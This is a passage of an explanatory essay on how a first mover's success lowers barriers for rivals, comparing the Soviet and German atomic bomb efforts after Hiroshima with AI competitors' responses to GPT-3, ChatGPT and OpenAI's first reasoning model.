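# How a first mover's success lowers the barriers for rivals

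## What does it mean for a first mover to lower the barriers?

A first mover is the state, firm or laboratory that first makes a technology work. The United States was the first mover in nuclear weapons, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has been a first mover several times in artificial intelligence (AI). A follower builds the same technology after the first mover has succeeded. Followers usually have an easier time because they know the technology works and can often get access to some of the first mover's designs, methods, people or products.

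How much easier a first mover makes it for rivals to follow matters in practice, because people who build powerful technologies often argue that if they don't build them, someone else will. In September 2026, while researchers at the leading American AI companies were publicly asking for restraint, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, making the same argument. He said the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really ..."

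Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, is more careful. In *Claude's Constitution*, its account of how Claude should behave, the company calls its work a calculated bet that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier, meaning the best performance anyone has reached at a given date. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it.

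The strict no-difference claim is that a rival would get the technology on the same date whatever the leader does. Bessent made the weaker claim that China wouldn't choose to stop, and he may well be right. But a rival that never pauses can still arrive later if it has less to copy. The Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts now compare Chinese AI developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If that comparison is right, the rival's date depends heavily on what the leader does, and the no-difference claim is false.

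The rival's date can depend on the first mover through several channels:

- Proof of feasibility is the knowledge that a thing can be done, gained from seeing that someone has done it.
- Espionage and departing staff carry designs, and sometimes skills, from the first mover to the follower.
- Published methods let a follower read how the first mover, or somebody close behind it, solved a problem.
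- Distillation, which exists only in AI, means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### Lag and acceleration

Suppose a follower succeeds four years after the leader, but would have succeeded six years after the leader if it had worked alone. The calendar lag, which is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same level, is four years. The acceleration, which is how much earlier the follower succeeds than it would have without the first mover, is two years.

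Let L be the leader's date, F the follower's actual date, and F* the date on which the follower would have succeeded alone. The lag is F − L and the acceleration is F* − F. The no-difference claim is that F* = F, so the acceleration is zero. We can calculate the lag from known dates, but we can only estimate the acceleration, because nobody can observe when the follower would have succeeded alone.

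The lag on its own is close to useless as evidence about acceleration. Here are three imaginary followers:

| Follower | Calendar lag | Time needed alone, from the leader's date | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | 4 years | 0 years |
| B | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| C | 4 years | 15 years | 11 years |

An outside observer sees the same short lag in each row, even though A was nearly there already and took nothing from the leader, while C would have had no chance without the leader. A short lag therefore doesn't show that the rival would have gotten there anyway, since heavy copying would also produce one. Sacks's "every month counts" overlooks this by treating the gap as if the leader and the rival progressed independently.

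AI is a current example. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, finds that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, describes the gap without American help as seven months plus X, where X is the acceleration China gets from American advances. ChinaTalk guesses that this gap would be 13 to 14 months, but the guess relies on a model of how much computing power each side has, and no one has observed a Chinese laboratory working in isolation to check it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that anyone deciding whether to slow down should consider how large the gap would be after slowing down.

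The lag is still useful for measuring how long an advantage lasts. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, cares about it because the time one country needs to match another's capabilities changes "who controls the future". But the lag doesn't show how a first mover's own success changed the date when its rival caught up.

A case from 2020 shows how people go about estimating the unobservable number, and how rough the result is. In May of that year OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model much larger than most people in the field had expected. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, dates what came next. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first equally good model whose developer opened it to outside researchers,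 Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. (Even the lag, then, depends on what one counts as catching up.)

Ben Cottier (2022), who wrote up this research in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, also tried for the acceleration. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work of Google and DeepMind on large language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. Part of his evidence is how surprising GPT-3 was, and he estimated that in three ways:

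- The average trend in computing power used for training pointed to a model like GPT-3 in June 2022, some 25 months after the real one. Cottier gave this a weight of 30%, since GPT-3 was never going to be an average model.
- Allowing for the fact that the biggest models often run well above the trend, the expected date moved to July 2020, only two months late. He gave this 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large models told him that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. This off-hand remark got 20%.

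The weighted average is about 11 months. But an early arrival doesn't by itself show that rivals moved sooner because of it, and the testimony from inside DeepMind is mixed. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told Cottier that the lab had begun scaling up its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, well before GPT-3, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

Even this careful work leaves a wide range for the acceleration, from one month to 18 months. Cottier thinks it unlikely that the acceleration was less than a month. That is one researcher's judgement, but it leaves little room for the strict no-difference claim in this case.

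### What a bomb and a language model require

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms in a chain reaction. Building one requires fissile material, which can sustain such a reaction, and a design that brings enough of it together quickly enough.

Producing the fissile material takes an industry. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest, which is chemically almost identical, requires enormous plants. The alternative, plutonium, hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to make it in nuclear reactors and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. The design is difficult too, but a physicist can write much of it down and a spy can carry the paper across a border, which is impossible with an enrichment plant.

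A large language model is a computer program that has learned from examples to produce text, including code. Building one takes data, computing power and training methods. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate text from the internet. Later they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which they give the model a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, and let it try different approaches until one works. The Hindustan Times reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

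Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or "weights". Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on machines they control. Customers send in questions and see only the answers, not the weights or the training process. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most of the main Chinese developers release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours.

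A model's outputs make distillation possible. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes distillation as simply prompting one model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another. A company can therefore learn something about building a competitor's product by being its customer, a convenience that countries developing nuclear weapons after the first did not have.

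Both technologies also depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work or working beside others who do it, and can't get from documents. Cottier ranked expertise second only to compute among the obstacles that held back developers of models like GPT-3. By expertise he meant the ability to get a very large training run to work, rather than to come up with new ideas. Much of this ability is probably tacit, so a follower can read every relevant paper and still lack it.

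### Why a stolen design can save no time

Copying a first mover helps a follower finish sooner only if it saves time on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the project's finishing date. Because the steps of a project overlap, adding up the time saved on everything the follower copied can overstate the acceleration.

A hypothetical bomb project has only two steps, which start on the same day. Designing the bomb takes two years and producing the fissile material takes five, so the bomb is ready at the end of year five. If a spy delivers a complete and correct design on the first day, the designers save two years of work, but the bomb is ready no sooner because the material still takes five years.

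The same theft would be valuable if the material took only one year. The project would then be waiting for its two-year design, and a stolen copy would let it finish in one year instead of two. If the material still took five years, a spy could help by stealing a production technique that cut this to one year. That would save four years on the material but only three on the bomb, because the project would still have to wait two years for its design.

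In a real project, physicists freed from design work by the theft might help at the plant, and a better design might need less material, so the theft will often save some time, though less than it seems. Still, a long list of stolen documents doesn't show that the theft sped the project up much, because that depends on what the project was waiting for.

The same reasoning applies to AI, where the slow step usually involves compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers a hypothetical follower that instantly understands every innovation in a rival's new model on the day of its release. The follower would still have to do its own training run, which would take perhaps three months, while the leader kept advancing. It may also have less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

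Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can replace some of the expensive trial and error. It may therefore shorten the compute-heavy step itself, whereas a stolen bomb design does not shorten the production of plutonium. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and describes the evidence as patchy.

### Making the task easier and making rivals want to try

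Besides making the work easier, a first success makes others want to achieve the same thing. A government that had never considered a bomb programme may start one, and a company that had been dividing its effort among several approaches may put everything into one. This added effort can also help a follower succeed sooner, even though the task itself may be no easier.

In *Information hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will try to repeat it and succeed. He treats this as an "idea hazard", in which a well-prepared developer needs no guidance beyond the general idea. He uses "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to relevant ideas that may already be in the open literature.

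In AI, the second effect is mostly called hype. Cottier defines hype as attention combined with the belief that a result is promising, and he thinks it mattered for GPT-3. Excitement grew massively after OpenAI published the paper, once people began posting demonstrations of what the model could do. The paper had already described the model, so the later excitement probably did more to make others want a similar model than to teach them how to build one.

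Proof that a problem can be solved makes the work easier, because a team can stop worrying that the whole approach is a dead end. It also helps the team's director get a budget. Epoch AI calls the combination a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record, in which one laboratory makes a breakthrough, the others realise that they can do it too, and they put a lot of effort into reproducing it.

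Strictly speaking, a first mover lowers the barriers only when a follower needs less time, money or skill to do the same thing. The first mover's success may also make rivals more eager, which is a separate effect, but it is often impossible to measure the two separately. For example, Cottier could not tell how much of his six-month figure for GPT-3 came from inside knowledge, how much from the published paper and how much from the hype.

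## What did Hiroshima tell other governments?

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Japan, on 6 August 1945. It had built the bomb in secret, in a wartime effort called the Manhattan Project, and from that day every government knew that such a weapon worked. People sometimes say that this was the bomb's main secret. How far that is true depends on what each government had already believed, and Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had believed quite different things.

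### What certainty is worth

Suppose a project costs 10 and pays 30 if it succeeds, and there is a 20% chance that it is possible at all. Its expected value is 0.2 × 30 − 10, or 6 − 10, which is −4, so a sensible government won't fund it. Then another country completes the same project. The chance that it is possible rises to 100%, and the project is now worth 30 − 10 = 20. It costs as much as before and the follower has learned nothing about how to do it, but a bad investment has become an excellent one. (A jump to 100% is a bit generous, since a project that the richest country can finish may still be beyond a poorer one.)

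With these numbers the project is worth funding whenever the chance of success is above one in three. A government that had put the chance at 50% would already be funding it, so a rival's success might lead that government to spend more but wouldn't change its decision to fund the project. Proof of feasibility should therefore matter most to governments that had rejected the project or given it very little money.

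A rival's success can also make a weapon more valuable to a government. Hiroshima did this as well as raising the estimated chance that a bomb project would work. If the weapon's value to a government doubles from 30 to 60 once an opponent has it, the project is worth 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2 even if the government still puts the chance of success at 20%, so the government will now fund it.

A government that knows which production method the leader used may also save money, because it can put its whole budget into that method. It might otherwise have to pay for five methods without knowing which will work. But an explosion alone doesn't reveal the method.

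### Ten German physicists hear the news

The nearest thing to a natural experiment on the effect of the news took place at Farm Hall, an English country house near Cambridge. From July 1945, British intelligence held ten German scientists there and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. Nearly all of them had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project. The ten included Werner Heisenberg, the project's most prestigious physicist, and Otto Hahn, whose experiments had led to the discovery of nuclear fission.

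Walther Gerlach had administered the German research. Two days before Hiroshima, he told the others that when a British officer asked what they had known of enemy work on uranium, he had answered "Absolutely nothing", according to the blog post *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

This wasn't quite true. In the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from the online history archive GHDI, Hahn remembers seeing signs of American interest up to 1940. Heisenberg recalls that about a year before the taped conversation, a man from the Foreign Office told him the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and asked whether this was possible. Heisenberg said, with complete conviction, that it was not.

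He was almost as sceptical on 6 August. "I don't believe a word of the whole thing", he said at dinner, after the BBC's first report. He suggested that some dilettante had bluffed the American government. Only the official announcement at nine o'clock convinced the group. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had already seen what such news would mean for a follower. If the bomb was easy and the Allies knew it, he said, they must also realise that German physicists would "soon find out how to do it" if they continued their research.

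Late that evening Heisenberg tried to work out for Hahn the critical mass, which is the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, go through his reasoning:

- Each fission releases two neutrons, which split two more nuclei, so after about 80 doublings the reaction has split some 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in a kilogram of uranium.
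- A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions and changes direction at random. In 80 such steps it typically ends up √80 × 6, or about 54, centimetres from where it began.
- The lump of uranium must therefore have a radius of 54 centimetres, which Heisenberg said would be about a ton.

A sphere of that size would actually weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. The method was also wrong. A chain reaction grows if fissions produce neutrons faster than they escape through the surface, which can happen in a far smaller lump. Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had "never worked it out".

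On 14 August, eight days after the news, he gave the other internees a lecture with the outlines of a proper calculation.

Historians disagree about how much Heisenberg knew before Hiroshima, so it is unclear whether he failed for six years and then succeeded in a week because he knew that the answer existed. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he did the calculation during the war. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) accepts that he never calculated a precise value, but lists several wartime estimates that were much better than a ton. Hahn remembered him saying 50 kilograms, and in June 1942 he reportedly told a field marshal that a bomb for a city like London would be "about the size of a pineapple". Gottstein worked under Heisenberg after the war and writes in his defence, but readers can check Hahn's recollection in the transcripts.

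*Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer* (McCauley, 2024) compares the formula in Heisenberg's Farm Hall lecture with one he derived in 1939 for the critical size of a reactor. The two are identical, and the formula applies equally well to a bomb, though Heisenberg didn't realize this in 1939. His results at Farm Hall were close to those the physicist Robert Serber presented in 1943 at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. If McCauley is right, Heisenberg had already had the formula he needed for six years, and Hiroshima gave him only a reason to apply it to a bomb.

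The experiment was far from clean. Heisenberg was a prisoner with little else to do, and from 7 August he and the others read the newspapers eagerly, so they knew more than the bare fact of the explosion. The record is also thin. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) explains that the British transcribed only what they thought important and reused the discs, and that almost all that survives is an English translation. Even with the critical mass explained in a lecture, a government would still have to produce the fissile material.

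### What the Germans had doubted

By 1942 the German physicists were sure that a bomb was possible in principle. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (1995), an edition of a talk that Heisenberg gave to senior officials that February, shows that he understood the basics of how to obtain the material. But he and his colleagues doubted that Germany could finish in time. In June they told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years with the resources at hand, and the government dropped the idea.

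The internees therefore learned from Hiroshima mainly how quickly the bomb had been built and on what scale. The Americans had built it during the war, for about two billion dollars, with a workforce that Heisenberg put at 180,000. Erich Bagge, one of the younger internees, admired them for "having the courage to risk so many millions". He said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, all the physicists would have lost their heads. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues wouldn't have had the moral courage to ask for 120,000 men.

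The German study *Mythos Atombombe* describes a similar caution in the army's original plan, which postponed work on an explosive until somebody had demonstrated a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi demonstrated one in Chicago in December 1942. According to a commentary in The New York Review of Books, his reactor convinced those who knew about it that the way to a bomb was open. The Germans didn't know about it. A first mover's proof helps only the followers who hear of it, and the Americans kept this one secret until they had a bomb.

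If the German physicists hadn't wanted to succeed, as Weizsäcker claimed at Farm Hall, certainty that a bomb could be built might have changed little about the German decision in 1942. Bernstein and Cassidy reject his claim as self-serving, and point out that Weizsäcker himself had offered the army an idea for a nuclear explosive in 1940. Physics Today reports that most historians took the Farm Hall transcripts to confirm Mark Walker's view that officials and scientists thought a bomb would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly. On that view, even proof that a bomb was a few years away might not have changed the decision.

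The internees also tried to guess which method the Americans had used. Paul Harteck, a chemist, suggested either huge numbers of mass spectrographs, which separate atoms by weight, or a process using light. Karl Wirtz bet on diffusion and thought it unlikely that the Americans had used plutonium from reactors. Harteck's first guess was good, since the Manhattan Project did use mass spectrographs for its first highly enriched uranium. But three days after Hiroshima, the Americans dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Even experts couldn't tell from the first explosion which routes they could safely abandon. The first mover's route also may not be the best one. Harteck's own group had worked on centrifuges during the war, and these later became one of the principal ways of enriching uranium, according to The New York Review of Books.

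### Britain needed no demonstration

British scientists had convinced themselves that a bomb was feasible more than five years before Hiroshima. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, were considering the standard objection that a bomb would take tons of uranium. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Frisch asked what would happen if they used only the lighter isotope, uranium-235. They calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams and concluded that a plant to separate the isotope would be worth building even if it cost as much as a battleship.

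Frisch and Peierls's figure was far too low. Amand Lucas explains in Europhysics News (2007) that they solved the correct equation but used values that were too optimistic. Because of their mistake, the British project was given the highest priority, and the mistake later helped start the Manhattan Project. Lucas contrasts this with an early German estimate of several tons, which in his view led Germany to give its bomb project low priority. Gottstein's list of smaller estimates makes Lucas's account of the German project doubtful, but doesn't affect his account of the British one.

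In 1941 a committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, also concluded that a bomb was feasible. So a government with good physicists could decide to pursue a bomb before any other country had built one, though Britain's scientists then joined the American project rather than finishing their own bomb during the war.

### What Moscow knew already

Some Soviet physicists were just as early. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged the military to organise work on atomic energy. But people in Moscow generally assumed that nobody could develop an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Högselius and Klüppelberg argue in *Bomb geographies* that spies' reports changed this. Shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were launching massive efforts to build a bomb. These reports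 were weaker proof than an explosion, since the British and Americans could have been wrong, but they showed that well-informed people thought the project worth a great deal of money.

The physicist Georgy Flerov reached the same conclusion without any secret reports. In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he got hold of some recent foreign scientific journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from them. According to a biographical notice by Scientific Russia, he inferred that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that their governments had made the work secret. The American Nuclear Museum says he first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet project, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin.

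Secrecy meant to protect the American project had thus given a competent reader evidence that it existed. (Gottstein reports that Soviet scientists later made a thorough check of American journals and found that every physicist capable of working on a bomb had stopped publishing. Heisenberg, meanwhile, had brought out a book on cosmic rays, from which they concluded that any German bomb work wasn't keeping him fully occupied.)

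Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943. The Wilson Center's digital archive page *Pervukhin, Mikhail* attributes this to both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports, though Flerov's letter is the more famous cause. The programme was still small in September 1944, when Kurchatov was pleading for more support from Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police.

### Did the explosion give away the main secret?

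Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans expected the bomb to work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow from inside the Manhattan Project, had reported the planned date of the first test. Yet Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the historian David Holloway's book of that name, describes leaders who felt no urgency. One Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Beria had suspected the reports were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future.

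Beria's suspicion that documents had been planted is the best evidence for historians who stress the information Hiroshima gave other governments, because an enemy can't fake the destruction of a city. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like", and promised he wouldn't be refused. By 1950 the US Central Intelligence Agency estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb.

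Holloway puts more weight on motive. In his account, the danger for Stalin was the American monopoly rather than the bomb as such, because the monopoly might let the United States shape the postwar settlement to its own advantage. He thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had kept him informed about theirs. Knowing that a bomb could be built made the project a safe investment, but the American monopoly explains why Stalin wanted it done as fast as possible.

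The two explanations fit together fairly well, since Beria needed proof that a bomb would work and Stalin needed the bomb itself. Some of the expansion might have come without the explosion, because the war in Europe had ended three months before Hiroshima and the Soviet Union had more people and materials to spare. Still, the claim that Hiroshima gave away the main secret is more convincing for the men who controlled the Soviet budget than for the physicists, who had wanted to build a bomb for years.

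The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than American intelligence had expected. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, reports a consensus that the earliest probable date was 1953. Houghton found that many of the estimates rested entirely on the American and German experiences, and both of those projects had started without knowing whether a bomb would work.

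## What did ChatGPT and the first reasoning model tell competitors?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary prose, on 30 November 2022. Its success showed rival companies that huge numbers of people wanted a product that several of them could already have offered. It showed them very little about what was technically possible, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima had shown governments that an atomic weapon could be built. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was closer to a technical demonstration, and a Chinese rival had a similar model about four months later.

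### The methods were already known

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, an earlier model, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. Human trainers wrote both sides of sample conversations, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers also ranked alternative replies from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a "reward model" that scores replies the way a person would. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give high-scoring replies. The underlying language model had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's release.

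Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, said there was nothing revolutionary about ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, he said Google, Meta and "half a dozen" startups had equivalent technology. LeCun worked for a competitor, so he had a reason to play down the achievement, but *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’* (Carpenter, 2023) reports that AI researchers generally agreed with his basic point.

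A company could have technology equivalent to ChatGPT's and still release a worse product. Meta had released two language models earlier in 2022. BlenderBot 3 got bad press for offensive and conspiratorial replies, and Meta took down the demo of Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days. Carpenter thinks ChatGPT did better because it had reached a threshold of reliability and because consumers care a lot about how a product feels to use. Competitors could learn this just by opening the ChatGPT website.

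### Even OpenAI underestimated the demand

OpenAI called the launch a research preview and did little to publicize it. The programmer Willison (2023) quotes a press account in which some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that it had reached a million within five days, and MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users in January. If OpenAI's own employees underestimated demand by a factor of ten or more, its rivals probably hadn't known how large it would be either.

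Google had the most to learn from ChatGPT, since it already had its own chatbot, LaMDA. Grant and Metz of The New York Times thought LaMDA could rival ChatGPT, but that Google might hesitate to use it. Advertising brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, and people who get a perfect answer don't click on ads. Chatbots also make things up and can produce hateful language, which could damage a brand Google had spent decades building.

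At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity by keeping LaMDA from the public. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation (Entrepreneur). But he also said that chat "really strikes a need that people seem to have" (9to5Google, 2022).

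Five days after the launch, Fortune (2022) still argued that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had little to gain from rushing out early projects that could damage trust or eat into its existing revenue. This was reasonable as long as nobody else had a popular chatbot. Google's technology had not changed since November, but once people could take their questions to ChatGPT, holding LaMDA back no longer protected the advertising business and might even endanger it.

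### How rivals responded

Google responded within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022), published on 21 December 2022, summarised a New York Times report that Google's leadership had declared a "code red". The Times reporters Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, wrote that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of many groups. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products before a conference expected in May.

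In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google had also asked for help from its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back in 2019. *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Grant, 2023) reports that more than 20 AI projects were in the works. In February, Google showed its own chatbot, Bard, in a demo that Mollman (2023) calls "demoralizing".

Less than three months had passed since ChatGPT's launch. A company starting from nothing could hardly have assembled a team, trained a large model and built a product in that time, so Google must have relied heavily on earlier work. ChatGPT probably brought the release forward, but it's hard to say by how much. Dean had told staff in December that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", so Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway.

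Anthropic is a clearer case of a company that was holding back a model it already had. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. By March 2023 it had started to release Claude, because the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. By Anthropic's own account, then, the timing of Claude's release depended on what other companies had already shown the public.

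Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later account from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said the company had held Claude back because it feared starting an arms race, and that the decision was "very commercially expensive". Both accounts come from the company and make it look rather good. But in both, the model existed before ChatGPT, so Anthropic can't have learned how to build it from ChatGPT.

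Investors also responded. According to Carpenter, Microsoft reportedly decided in January 2023 to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, the first mover. If a success brings money to both the leader and its rivals, they may all reach the next level sooner while the lag between them stays the same, so measuring only the lag would miss the effect.

Followers can also alarm the leader. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff his own "code red" memo because Google's Gemini was gaining ground. Fortune (2025) reports that he promised in it to release a new reasoning model the following week.

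### What forecasters expected from GPT-4

OpenAI had considered this problem before it launched its next major model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a short section on what OpenAI calls "acceleration risk", the risk that a launch sets off a race that lowers safety standards, worsens norms and brings more powerful AI sooner. The term covers more than a follower finishing sooner.

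The company recruited forecasters, whom it chose for their measured track record in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The changes included the timing, the publicity and the way OpenAI sold access. The forecasters predicted that two changes, among others, would reduce the risk:

- delaying the launch by a further six months, on top of the six months OpenAI had already spent on safety research, risk assessment and other preparation;
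- launching with less publicity than GPT-3 had received.

OpenAI didn't wait the further six months. It also warned that quiet publicity has limits, especially when a model offers something new that anyone can use. ChatGPT, for example, drew attention even though OpenAI had launched it so quietly that many of its own employees didn't notice.

The exercise indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. The report omits the number of forecasters and how much difference they expected the delay to make, so a six-month wait could have held rivals back by a week or by half a year. Acceleration risk also covers safety standards and norms, so the forecasters may have expected the delay to improve those without changing any rival's release date much. People who do well in forecasting contests may not know what Google is developing, and OpenAI itself calls the method experimental.

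I would be a mistake to ignore the result, though.

OpenAI published a forecast that its launch would make a difference, even though a company about to launch a product has a strong incentive to believe otherwise. It also found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by raising demand for competing products there. This fits ChatGPT's recent launch, where the main news was the demand for it.

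### From o1 to R1

A reasoning model works through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call the computing power it uses while answering "test-time compute", as distinct from training compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, showed that longer reasoning gave better results on hard problems, but OpenAI didn't publish the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and published a training method that others could follow.

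Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured the gap with a set of tests that includes competition mathematics and very hard expert questions. They set the best result of the period at 100 and scored every other model relative to it. R1 started 12.1 points behind the leading closed model, compared with 35.8 points for Meta's Llama 2 in the previous period. An updated R1 closed the initial gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The latest intervals in the paper, measured the same way, are about five and six months.

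So DeepSeek needed about four months to release a model of the same kind and more than eight to match the original on these tests. Even the longer figure may understate the gap, because developers can train specifically for well-known tests. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

There are three main explanations for DeepSeek's speed, and they can all be partly true.

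Once the first reasoning model was out, a laboratory that had been unsure whether long reasoning would work could put most of its effort into it. Cloutier and colleagues write that many in the field consider the model's release the day they knew that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things a person can, was coming. But those people may not include the ones who were running DeepSeek's experiments.

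**Work already under way.** By mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute. DeepSeek also had a strong model to start from, since its V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. The timing supports this explanation too. If a training run takes around three months, as in Epoch AI's hypothetical case, a follower that began only after seeing o1-preview would have had about one month for everything else. (Teaching an existing model to reason may take less time than a full training run, so this isn't conclusive.)

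But work that began before September 2024 wasn't necessarily independent of OpenAI. The company had already published a paper on rewarding a model for its reasoning steps and hired the researcher Noam Brown. Cloutier and colleagues think both pointed towards reasoning. A rival could have drawn the right conclusion from them long before the launch, much as Flerov did from the missing physics articles.

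DeepSeek could have used distillation, training its model on OpenAI's outputs, to skip some of the trial and error. Cloutier and colleagues describe a pattern in which rivals identify the leader's key advances, reverse-engineer them and replicate them, and they say distillation makes secrets even harder to keep. Their account covers several years and many companies, so it can't show how much distillation contributed to R1.

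Which explanation is right matters because it determines what OpenAI could have done to delay R1. If the demonstration was decisive, only keeping o1 secret would have worked. If DeepSeek learned mostly from the outputs, OpenAI could have announced its results and still delayed R1 by withholding the model. If DeepSeek was going to finish in January 2025 anyway, neither would have delayed R1, and the no-difference claim would be true in this case. DeepSeek's internal records from before 12 September 2024 would largely settle the question.

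### Two cases and no control group

Measuring the effect of ChatGPT or o1 properly would require a comparable laboratory that never heard about them, and none exists. The closest usable comparison is between Google before ChatGPT's release and Google after it. Google had LaMDA in both periods, but within three weeks of the release it was moving whole teams onto AI products. Together with Anthropic's account of Claude, this is good evidence that ChatGPT changed when companies released models they already had, but much weaker evidence that it changed when they built better ones.

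The only evidence about R1 is that it came soon after the first reasoning model, which all three explanations predict. Both cases are also famous partly because rivals reacted so quickly. A fair sample would include AI releases that competitors saw and ignored, but histories of the field rarely mention those.

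## How much time did espionage save the Soviet atomic bomb project?

The bomb that the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki. Soviet spies had obtained a description of the American design about four years earlier. Most estimates of the time espionage saved fall between one and two years, but these are rough guesses, mainly because Moscow had the design long before it had any plutonium for a bomb.

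### Who passed what to Moscow

The first reports came from Britain. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a senior government figure, leaked the MAUD committee's finding that a uranium bomb was feasible. He insisted until his death that he had given Moscow nothing important, but Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that KGB files later identified him as the source. A second British agent, Donald Maclean, sent word at about the same time, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)* (1995), a US Department of Energy history.

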